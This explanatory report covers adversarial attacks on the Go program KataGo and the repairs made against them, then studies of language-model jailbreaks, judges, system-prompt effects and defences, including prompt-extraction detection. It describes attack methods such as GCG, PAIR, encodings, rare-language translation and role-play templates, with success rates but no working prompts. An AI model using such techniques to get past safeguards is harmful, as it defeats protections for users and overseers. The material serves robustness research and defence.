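In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy instead of from an empty board. The developer added other cyclic positions as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. A comment under *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. It also argued that rings of stones had previously been too rare in self-play for the network to learn a general rule about them.

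Training on these positions worked against the original attack. The May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary without using search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues write that the defended KataGo never loses to that adversary.

New adversaries did much better. The table gives their results against successive versions of KataGo. The last column shows the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train KataGo.

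| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
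| May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, explains that in the gift attack, which does not involve rings, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would then recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively dead survives. To find a new attack, the researchers had started training this adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it learned the cyclic attack.

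In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the December cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0% in 200 games, so by the zero-failure formula its true win rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. That bound holds for further games against that adversary, but the method used to train the earlier adversaries then produced another cyclic adversary, which won 75% of its games at eight times as many visits as the gift adversary's games.

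This last adversary also took little compute to train, 9% of what went into KataGo, and most of that was spent on the older adversary it started from. Adapting the older adversary to the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's roughly 41,500.

The new weaknesses seem to have been there all along. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also beat older versions, and the developer found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too. This matches the pattern in Redwood's injury classifier.

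### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Attack positions made up only a tiny part of KataGo's training, and the developer cared mainly about ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained more heavily against attacks, using a method called iterated adversarial training. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the program until it resisted the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the updated program or they reached their computing limit. When they trained the program, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

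With at least 16 visits per move, the final program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, which it had trained against. With more search, it lost only a few percent of games to them. A test against just those eight opponents and the original would have suggested that the program was robust.

The researchers then trained three adversaries against the final program. The first was the adversary from the arms race, which they trained for a ninth round. The other two had no access to the intermediate programs. One, which they named "atari" after the Go term for a stone about to be captured, started from the early version that predated the cyclic attack. The other, which they named "stall" because it passes on its first few turns, started from the original cyclic adversary.

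| Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

All three used some form of the cyclic attack, which the program had by then been defending against for nine rounds.

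The amount of search makes a big difference. The ninth-round adversary shows that the final program is not robust even at 4,096 visits, although the adversary had never practised against more than 512. Testing at 4,096 visits with only the atari and stall adversaries would have suggested that the program was fairly robust. Tseng and colleagues can't say why some attacks still work against deeper search and others don't, but they suggest that it may depend on the amount of training, the starting point, or chance. They found that extra search helps KataGo less against the strongest adversaries than against a copy of itself.

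The intermediate rounds suggest that a failed attack can be weak evidence of robustness. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did poorly against the repaired program when the program used at least 16 visits. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, they might have reported that the repairs were working. But the ninth-round adversary beat all three of those programs, even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck. The original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked.

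The training made the program better at resisting tricks but somewhat weaker overall, although in theory resisting tricks and playing well are the same skill in Go. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final program.

### A transformer network

The vulnerability may have come from the network's design. KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate whether a group is safe using a local method that fails for large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch, using only its own self-play games. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

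The transformer had not been trained on cyclic attacks, yet the original adversary won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A version of the adversary adapted to the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

These two figures show the difference between an attack made for another program and one made for this program more clearly than anything else in the study. Even with no defence, the transformer would have scored 97.5% on a suite containing only the original adversary. However, the adapted attack took a relatively large amount of compute, about 410 GPU-days compared with 563 to train the transformer.

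The result rules out convolution as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play, since a program that trains only against its own style of play may never explore the positions it misjudges. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

The paper reports seven campaigns, counting each training run against a finished defence as one. All seven produced an adversary that won most of its games against the program when the program used at least 512 visits. If the campaigns were independent, seven successes out of seven would put the success rate above 65% with 95% confidence. They were not independent, because they used one attack algorithm and several started from the same older adversaries. Even so, it seems unlikely that the defender lost all seven through bad luck.

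### One attack to people, many to the program

Nearly all the successful attacks were cyclic, so a person would put them in the same family. They differ in details such as the size and shape of the group inside the ring, and whether the adversary builds that group before or after KataGo claims the surrounding area. Tseng and colleagues found these differences subtle, and thought that a person who knew how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all. An amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time.

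Training the programs on one version of the attack made them resist that version but often left them vulnerable to the next. Human judgments of similarity therefore did not predict where robustness would transfer.

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Cyclic positions vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, how solidly its stones connect, whether it encloses a safe space of its own, and how many empty points each group has left. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. Self-play explores the corresponding situations without rings fairly well, but rings are rare, and the network doesn't apply enough of what it has learned to them. An adversary finds one or two of the resulting flaws, more or less at random, and once it is winning, its training doesn't push it to find others.

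This account slightly weakens the contrast between people and programs. The developer points out that fights of this general kind can be hard even for professionals who have studied them for a lifetime. The term "cyclic attack" covers a varied set of positions, only some of which are easy, although the programs also failed on the easy ones.

The gift attack shows the opposite mismatch, in which the network treats two different situations as the same. The shape the adversary builds also appears in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the rule against repetition has no effect. When the developer changed that rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule decides the outcome and is one of the network's inputs. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

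This makes it harder for the filter's owner to decide what counts as an eleventh disguise. The filter may have blocked all 52 requests in fictional form, but those cover only the kind of fiction these testers write. Another prompt that any reader would call fiction might be as new to the filter as a disguise that isn't on the list. A disguise that looks new to people might also trigger the filter for the same reason as an old one. The owner can't tell whether a prompt is new to the filter without testing it.

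### Would more attacks have been enough?

Tseng and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. Training the program to resist known attacks took a total of 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Later repairs to KataGo may also have become easier. The December 2023 cyclic adversary lost its effect soon after the developer added its positions to the training data, whereas KataGo had needed several hundred million training steps to become resistant to the original.

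Some attacks became harder too. The atari adversary learned to beat the final program at low visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one, but it then stopped improving at high visits, where the original had succeeded quickly. The cyclic adversary trained on the December 2023 network almost always built the same shape inside the ring, so the researchers suspected that the repairs had left fewer working attacks. But the next adversary needed only about a quarter as much additional training, against a network with more repairs. The researchers attributed this mostly to chance and to differences in the training schedule, so the amount of training one attack needs is a noisy measure of robustness.

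They infer from these results that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The obstacle is the effort needed to find attacks, so they recommend developing faster search methods that produce more varied adversaries. They also suggest training against a population of different strategies, and using defences that keep updating while an attacker is probing them.

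The experiment doesn't refute this idea. Each of the nine adversaries descended from the one before, so they were closer to one lineage than to nine independent attacks, and a more varied collection might have taught the program more. The developer's account gives a reason for doubt, because the enormous number of cyclic positions could require an enormous collection unless the network begins to generalise. The theoretical limit on the number of repairs doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has a useful estimate of it for a large neural network.

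Whether compute requirements favour attackers depends on whether an attack is compared with the repair that followed it or with the training of the program. An attack took far more compute than the repair, which favours a defender who hears about every attack and can tolerate losing a few games first. But most attacks on the convolutional programs took a small fraction of the compute used to train the program, which favours an attacker who needs only one success, even though the repair took less still.

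### Go programs since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other combined convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

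That is a large improvement for a network that wasn't trained against the attack, and it suggests that design matters more than the 2024 transformer result implied. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network. The 2024 transformer had also done well against the original adversary, until researchers trained a new one against it.

In May 2024, KataGo's developer released a larger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test because it would have required changes to their software. An even larger one followed in April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, describes a newer transformer design that plays significantly better at about the same speed. These announcements concern playing strength, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to train new adversaries against the 2026 networks, so the win rates from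 2024 may not hold for them.

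## How scores differ from one attack to another on language models

In the Go experiments, researchers had to train every new attack. With language models, they can run dozens of published jailbreaks on the same model and check how well its score on some attacks predicts its score on others.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

For *Jailbreak Foundry*, researchers used AI agents to turn 30 jailbreak methods, from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025, into working code. They ran each method on ten models, using one standard set of harmful requests and one judge, GPT-4o, to decide which replies counted as successes. Each method is an attack family in its own right. Results for three of the models:

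| Model | Mean success rate | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% (six methods) | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% (15 methods) | 82% |

All 30 methods had success rates above 40% in their original papers, usually against GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but half of them never worked on GPT-OSS-120B. One method succeeded against that model 82% of the time and another 51%, although the mean success rate of 9% makes the model look robust.

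Five of the 30 methods reached a success rate of 20% on GPT-OSS-120B. Suppose a tester who doesn't know which five they are picks five methods at random. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance of missing all five is

C(25, 5) / C(30, 5) = 53,130 / 142,506, or about 37%

More than a third of testers who picked five of the 30 methods at random would find that none of the five reached a 20% success rate. A tester would need to pick 13 methods to bring that chance below 5%. Missing the two methods with success rates of 82% and 51% is even more likely, since 69% of random suites of five would include neither.

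Results on other models are only a limited guide to which methods will work on a given model. One method succeeded 100% of the time on Qwen3-14B, 94% on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-OSS-120B. One broad class of disguise averaged 65% success on GPT-5.1 and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B. Methods that revise a prompt after seeing the model's replies succeeded more often than methods that try many random variations on GPT-4 (71.5% against 45.0%), but less often on GPT-5.1 (26.8% against 50.9%).

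Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the score depends on the particular pairing of model and attack and can't be predicted by adding the model's overall weakness to the attack's overall strength. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates that a similar interaction, between model and benchmark, accounted for about 59% of the variance in scores on general safety benchmarks, which mostly don't involve attacks. It also estimates how well the models' relative positions carry over to other benchmarks and test setups, using a coefficient that would be 1 if they carried over perfectly. The estimate was 0.25, but it is very rough because there were only five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88.

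### One attack, many settings

Even a single method has settings, such as the wording of its template or the number of times it revises a prompt. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures of how much the settings matter. The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best setting with the average one:

VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

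It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of harmful requests on which at least one setting succeeds. They tested two attacks on small open models with 100 requests:

| Attack | Model | Settings | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated rewriting | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
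| Repeated rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Encoding | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Encoding | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The rewriting attack comes with three templates. On Mistral-7B, the best template failed on 31 of the 100 requests, but at least one of the others succeeded on 19 of those 31. So a model that resists one version of an attack on a given request may well fail against another version on the same request. If the three templates had succeeded independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 93% of requests, not far above the actual 88%.

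Some of this gain may come from having more attempts. The attacking model's rewrites can vary by chance, so running the best template three times would probably also have raised its score. VSM also depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding ten useless settings would raise VSM without changing how dangerous the attack is. Useless settings leave Union Coverage unchanged, but adding settings can only raise it, never lower it.

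### Judges, attempts and code

A success rate also depends on how the tester measures it. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. One method only searched for refusal phrases, another used a trained classifier, and the third used a language model to check whether the reply gave specific, convincing help.

Translating requests into languages with few speakers ranked first of the eight attacks when the phrase check judged success (96.0%) and last when the language model did (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) attributes this kind of disagreement to judges defining success differently.

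Changing the number of attempts can also reverse which attack scores higher. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while a fictional template scored 32% with a single reply. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the template five replies, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the template 66%. They changed two things about the rewriting attack at once, and they don't claim statistical significance because they never repeated the full runs, but differences this large are unlikely to come just from which 50 requests they used.

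They also sent Llama 2 the plain requests, with no attack. With one try per request, none succeeded according to any judge. With 100 tries per request, the language-model judge counted at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests.

Small programming choices also affect scores. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one model with several reasonable versions of the code, and the attack's success rate varied between 71% and 85%. The rate fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts.

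### The same attack under another system prompt

Deployed chatbots nearly always have a system prompt, while most jailbreak tests use the model's default. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. They tested three attacks on seven open models from 2023 and 2024, using five system prompts that each gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or anxious. None of the system prompts was about safety. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request under all five.

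On Llama-2-7B, one attack succeeded 2% of the time with the default and 58% with the conscientious personality. On Llama-3.1-8B, another attack's success rate fell from 54% with the default to 2% with one of the personalities. No personality was reliably safe or unsafe. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rates of the other two attacks by only 4 and 0 points.

In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default system prompt. This isn't strong evidence that the default is unusually safe. If the six system prompts were interchangeable, at least one of the other five would be expected to give a higher success rate than the default five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 pairs. The result is still a little surprising, because the researchers had generated the attack prompts against the default, which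 should have given the attacks an advantage there.

Park and colleagues summarise this variation in a State Sensitivity Indicator, which is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rate across the six system prompts, so a higher value means less variation. By default, one attack succeeds about equally often against Llama-3-8B (88%) and Llama-3.1-8B (90%). Their indicators are 0.88 and 0.62, because some personalities cut the rate for Llama-3.1-8B to as little as 38%, while the rate for Llama-3-8B never fell below 72%.

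### Guessing the next attack's score

All this variation limits what a tester can predict about a new attack. Suppose attacks are independent draws from one population, and a model's success rates on k of them have standard deviation s. Then

typical error in the population's average = s / √k

typical error in predicting the next attack = s × √(1 + 1/k)

More attacks shrink the first error toward zero, but the second never falls below s.

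Nguyen and colleagues' eight attacks on Vicuna had success rates between 6% and 100% according to the language-model judge, with a mean of 47% and a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. That mean would typically be off by about 10 points as an estimate of the average success rate across attacks, and by about 30 as a prediction of the next attack's success rate. If the same spread held across 800 attacks, the first error would fall to 1 point, but the second would still be 28.

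The typical error of 30 points assumes that the next attack is run with the same judge, number of attempts and system prompt. When only the system prompt changed, one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B had a standard deviation of 20 points. If success rates on Vicuna varied about as much with the system prompt, independently of the attack, the typical error for the next attack would rise to about 36 points. Since success rates must be between 0% and 100%, a prediction with that much error rules out very little.

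### How MLCommons chooses and protects its attacks

The MLCommons benchmark tries to cover the differences between attacks with a taxonomy of mechanisms. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to the one mechanism that best describes it and report results by category. In the first full release, they dropped one of the twelve attacks because the judge couldn't handle it, which left one of the eight categories with no result.

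In a test of eight open models, the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while four other attack categories, including encodings and direct commands to ignore the rules, produced them 12% to 15% of the time. The average under attack therefore depends on the mix of categories tested.

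To keep developers from training their models on the benchmark, MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks it uses, which requests it pairs them with, the finished prompts, the code, or the models and instructions that make up the judge. The requests that the team used to choose each attack's settings don't count toward the score. The team also barred models that had helped to write attacks or judge replies from being tested, but one such model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was tested anyway.

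These precautions are incomplete. The harmful requests come from a public practice set, though MLCommons intends to switch to a private one. The benchmark also uses only known attacks, so developers may have trained against many of them without knowing which ones the benchmark includes.

The judge is a bigger problem. On replies that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its false-alarm rate must be far lower on the benchmark as a whole, because otherwise even a perfectly safe model would get an unsafe rate of 37.9%, twice the average that MLCommons measured under attack. Nobody can correct the scores without knowing how much lower it is. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

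### Random attacks and expert attacks

Some predictions from one set of attacks to another do work. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 for the safety organisation FAR.AI. They made two sets of attacks from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine in more than 100 million ways. One set had 1,000 random combinations, and the other had 500 that an experienced tester put together by hand. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biology.

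| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For the two weaker models, the researchers compared average success rates in each of the five fields. Random attacks nearly always did best in the same fields as expert attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and field. Random attacks were therefore good at identifying the fields where a model was weakest, but they understated how weak it was. An expert's attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

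These counts may be too low. The automatic judges missed about 24% of the successes that people found, and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that always worked would score about 76% overall, barely enough to count as universal, but only about 67% in biology, which is too low.

The expert and the random generator also built their attacks from the same components, so the correlation is evidence about a shift within one family of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they note can be especially effective against the most robust models. The two rows of zeros are therefore weak evidence about robustness to an adaptive attacker.

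### A new model or a new attack

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) report the most striking success at prediction, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent 2,622 prompts from one jailbreak suite to 82 models from 24 providers. They then asked how few of those prompts they would need to send a new model to predict its success rate on the whole suite.

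Their method converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then places models that reply similarly close together on a map. A new model's predicted success rate depends partly on its neighbours on the map and partly on the share of the few prompts that worked on it. The researchers used 79 of the models, repeatedly treating 50 as known and the other 29 as new.

With 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than the full suite, the method scored 0.94 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter of models. Random guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With ten prompts, the method scored 0.84.

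At 50 prompts, most of the reduction in testing comes from ordinary sampling, because 50 random prompts from a fixed suite estimate the suite's result to within about 7 points. The method then gives 84% of the weight to the share of prompts that worked, and adding the map reduces the average error by only about 0.3 percentage points. With only five prompts, the map reduces the error by about 5 points. Prompts with no harmful content were about as useful for placing models on the map as the typical harmful category, so models seem to differ in some general way that affects how easily attacks succeed against them.

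The method also worked on 100 versions of one small model that differed only in their system prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80% across the versions, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that the system prompt matters a great deal. With 50 prompts, the method scored 0.86 at finding the most vulnerable quarter of the versions.

These results concern new models, but the owner of a filter worries about new attacks. In a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, Helm and colleagues add a row, test 50 of its 2,622 cells, and predict the rest from those cells and the complete rows for other models. A new attack adds a column, and all of its cells are empty before anyone invents the attack. Helm and colleagues also predicted results on one category of prompts from results on another, but the categories are topics of harm, such as adult content, and don't distinguish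 between ways of disguising a request.

Once an attack exists, researchers could use the same approach on its column, running the attack on a few models and predicting how well it works on the rest. They would need to choose those models carefully. One attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 and every time against Qwen3-14B, but never against GPT-OSS-120B, which researchers probably would not have predicted from the first two results.

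## Language-model defences tested on attacks they were not built for

Jailbreak scores usually describe models as their developers released them. Someone who builds a defence can also deliberately leave some attacks out of its training, then test whether it stops them. In recent tests of this kind, the left-out attacks succeeded a few percent of the time or less. But researchers who attack finished defences have beaten most of them more than 90% of the time.

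### Leaving out one family

In leave-one-family-out testing, the company would train its filter on nine of its ten disguises, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until it had left out each disguise once. This is a harder test than setting aside 52 of the 520 prompts at random, because a random split would put every disguise in both the training and test sets.

The procedure produces ten filters, but the company will install an eleventh, trained on all ten disguises. The average score therefore describes the company's method of building filters. It is a fair estimate for a new disguise only if that disguise resembles the ten as much as they resemble each other. Even a perfect result on ten disguises leaves the upper bound on the failure rate for new ones at 26%.

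### What can leak between families

Leakage is anything the training and test attacks share but a future attack might lack. In the company's suite, for example, all ten disguises contain the same 52 requests, so a filter could learn to recognise those requests and block the tenth disguise without learning anything about disguises. The company can prevent this by training the filter on nine disguises of 42 requests and testing it on the tenth disguise of the other ten requests.

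Shared templates are harder to spot, because many published attacks extend earlier ones and differ from them mainly in name. If one language model wrote the prompts for several attacks, they may also share its turns of phrase, which a filter can learn. If the harmless prompts all cover one topic, such as school maths, a detector can tell them from attacks by topic alone, and it will then look equally good on every attack family.

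Lastly, if developers look at the score on the held-out attack family and change the design until it improves, that family has effectively become part of the training.

Some overlap between the attacks a defence was built for and those it is tested on is fine, though. Every jailbreak contains a harmful request, and future ones will too, so a defence that has learned to recognise harmful requests in general should also work against new disguises.

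### Training on plain requests

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking favourable result. Its defence does not change the model's weights. It selects a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text, and learns when to strengthen or weaken the output of each. It is trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with the model's usual answers.

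The researchers tested five open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on nine types of prompt. In the main experiment, they trained on three types and held out the other six. The three were undisguised harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, and prompts from GCG, a program that uses a model's internals to search for a string of characters that gets a request answered.

Leakage is a concern in that experiment because five of the six held-out types also search for strings using the model's internals, and one of them extends GCG. Only PAIR works in a clearly different way, using a second language model to rewrite the request in response to each reply.

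A further experiment is more informative. The researchers trained each version on a single type of harmful prompt, using just 15 harmful examples and 15 harmless ones. Averaging their results over the five models and the eight types absent from training gives:

| Harmful examples in training | Success rate of the eight other types, no defence | The same, with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests | 31.2% | 3.9% |
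| Jailbreaks written by people | 27.0% | 1.8% |
| GCG | 28.6% | 2.9% |

The version trained on plain requests is the clearest case, because its training examples contained no attack techniques. The separation wasn't quite complete, since the researchers tuned the general training settings on a few human-written and GCG examples. This version cut the success rate of the other eight types by a factor of eight, probably because the models could already refuse and training extended that refusal to harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

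The defence did this with little harm to ordinary use. The models still gave helpful answers to 98.5% of harmless requests, compared with 99.1% without it. Checking this is essential because a model that refuses nearly everything will pass any held-out test. When the researchers instead retrained all of each model's weights on 30 examples of the three original types, the models refused 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of harmless requests.

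### Detecting attempts to steal a system prompt

Some attackers try to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, which may contain a company's confidential instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called AdvGuard. It checks each query on its own, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the same session, so that a long series of reworded attempts forms a connected cluster. If a cluster becomes unusually large, a neural network uses its shape to classify whether it is an attack.

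The researchers trained a detector on three of four published families of prompt-theft attack and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested it on each family. Each test used about 2,000 clusters, half of them harmless. The detector caught every attack from three of the families and 99.9% of those from the other, with no false alarms.

The detector's design helps to explain these almost perfect scores. The network that judges clusters receives only the pattern of links between queries and numbers for how similar the linked queries are, without the text itself. All four families send many variations on a theme, so they probably give this network similar inputs, however different their wording. A new family whose queries had little in common with each other would be a real test. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may be less sensitive to attacks with very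 varied wording, and they exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

The cluster check also starts only once a cluster has 30 queries. Until then, AdvGuard relies on checking each query individually. Used alone, this individual check caught 69% of attack queries in an experiment with multi-turn conversations and at least 95% in one with other attack collections.

AdvGuard did slightly worse in more realistic traffic, where one query in ten was an attack. It caught between 91% and 100% of attack queries, depending on the attack family and the harmless queries mixed in. The false-alarm rate also varied with the harmless queries. In a test that mixed all four attack families, AdvGuard flagged 0.1% of harmless queries from one collection of conversations and 3.4% of those from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

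Four families is also a small sample. If each counts as one independent trial and the detector passes all four, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the share of new families that would evade it.

The same researchers ran two general-purpose detectors on the four families, without retraining them. PromptGuard comes from Meta, and LLM Guard comes from the security company Protect AI. The ranges below cover five collections of harmless queries:

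| How the attack produces its queries | Caught by PromptGuard | Caught by LLM Guard | Caught by AdvGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated paraphrasing | 94–97% | 92–96% | 91–100% |
| Random mutation | 91–95% | 93–95% | 93–100% |
| Optimisation on a stand-in model | 57% | 77–78% | 94–99% |
| A trained attack program | 35% | 71–72% | 94–100% |

Based on the first two families, a tester would have expected PromptGuard to catch more than nine in ten attacks from the next, but it caught only about one in three from the last. The comparison is slightly unfair to both products because they are meant to detect attacks in general, not prompt theft in particular. Their developers may also have trained them on some of these families, so the table shows how much accuracy can drop from one family to another, but not how much of the drop is due to novelty.

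### New models and new requests

A defence may also have to stop a familiar attack on a new model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked for good combinations of existing defences, such as a prompt filter with a reply filter. From 19 attacks and 15 defences, they chose five attacks to represent the rest and measured how much each combination of defences reduced those attacks' success rates on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They recommended three combinations, then tested them on two newer models with a different set of 200 harmful requests, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the first set.

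| Priority | Reduction in success on the older models | On GPT-5.4-mini | On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Quality of answers | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Low memory use | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The reductions carried over almost unchanged, which is useful for a company that wants to keep its filter when it replaces the model behind it. Because the requests were new, the simplest kind of leakage can't explain the result. The test was also stricter than many, because it counted an attack as successful on a request if any of its tries worked, and some attacks had up to 80 tries. The security combination refused only about 8% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the low-memory one 1.2%.

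But the five attacks were the same throughout, so these results cover new models and new requests, not new attacks. The reductions are also relative. An 85% cut lowers a 90% success rate to 13.5% and a 10% success rate to 1.5%.

Luo and Han picked the five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they note that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They chose this method because picking attacks that beat certain defences could look like cherry-picking, and running every attack against every defence would have taken too many resources.

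### Adapting a filter to a few examples

An earlier paper, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), measured how far a fix extends beyond the attacks that prompted it. The researchers assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through, and asked how quickly a developer could block others of the same kind after noticing one. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy, applying it to other harmful requests, and the defender retrained a filter on them.

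The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also built a variant of each strategy that the defender had not seen. For example, where the original strategy put requests into one code, the variant used another. The filter cut the success rate of these variants by 93.6%. Protection therefore extended to the variants, but they kept 6.4% of their original success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% kept by attacks using the original strategies.

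The harmful requests in the training and test sets didn't overlap, which removes one source of leakage. The imitations cut the average attack success rate across both test sets from 12% to 1.3%. One alternative filter used text patterns that a language model had written to match the observed attacks. It worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants, as one would expect of a filter that depends on exact wording.

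All six variants were closely related to strategies in the training set, so the experiment measures transfer between similar attacks. It did not test a wholly new strategy. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the filter adapts might design attacks to exploit that.

### The same method aimed at the defended model

Obidov and colleagues' study includes a direct comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. They ran GCG and PAIR again, this time letting both methods work on the defended models. In the earlier test, the prompts were fixed. (The success rates without a defence are identical in both tests, which suggests that the fixed prompts came from attacks on the undefended models.) The defence had again trained only on plain requests and harmless prompts. Averages over the five models:

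| Method | No defence | Defence, fixed prompts | Defence, attack aimed at it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

GCG succeeded about two and a half times as often, and PAIR about three times as often, when aimed at the defence. The defence still kept about three quarters of its protection, though results varied by model. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts made the defence look much stronger than it was. It cut PAIR's success rate from 28.5% to 1.7% with fixed prompts, but only to 21.7% when PAIR could work on the defended model.

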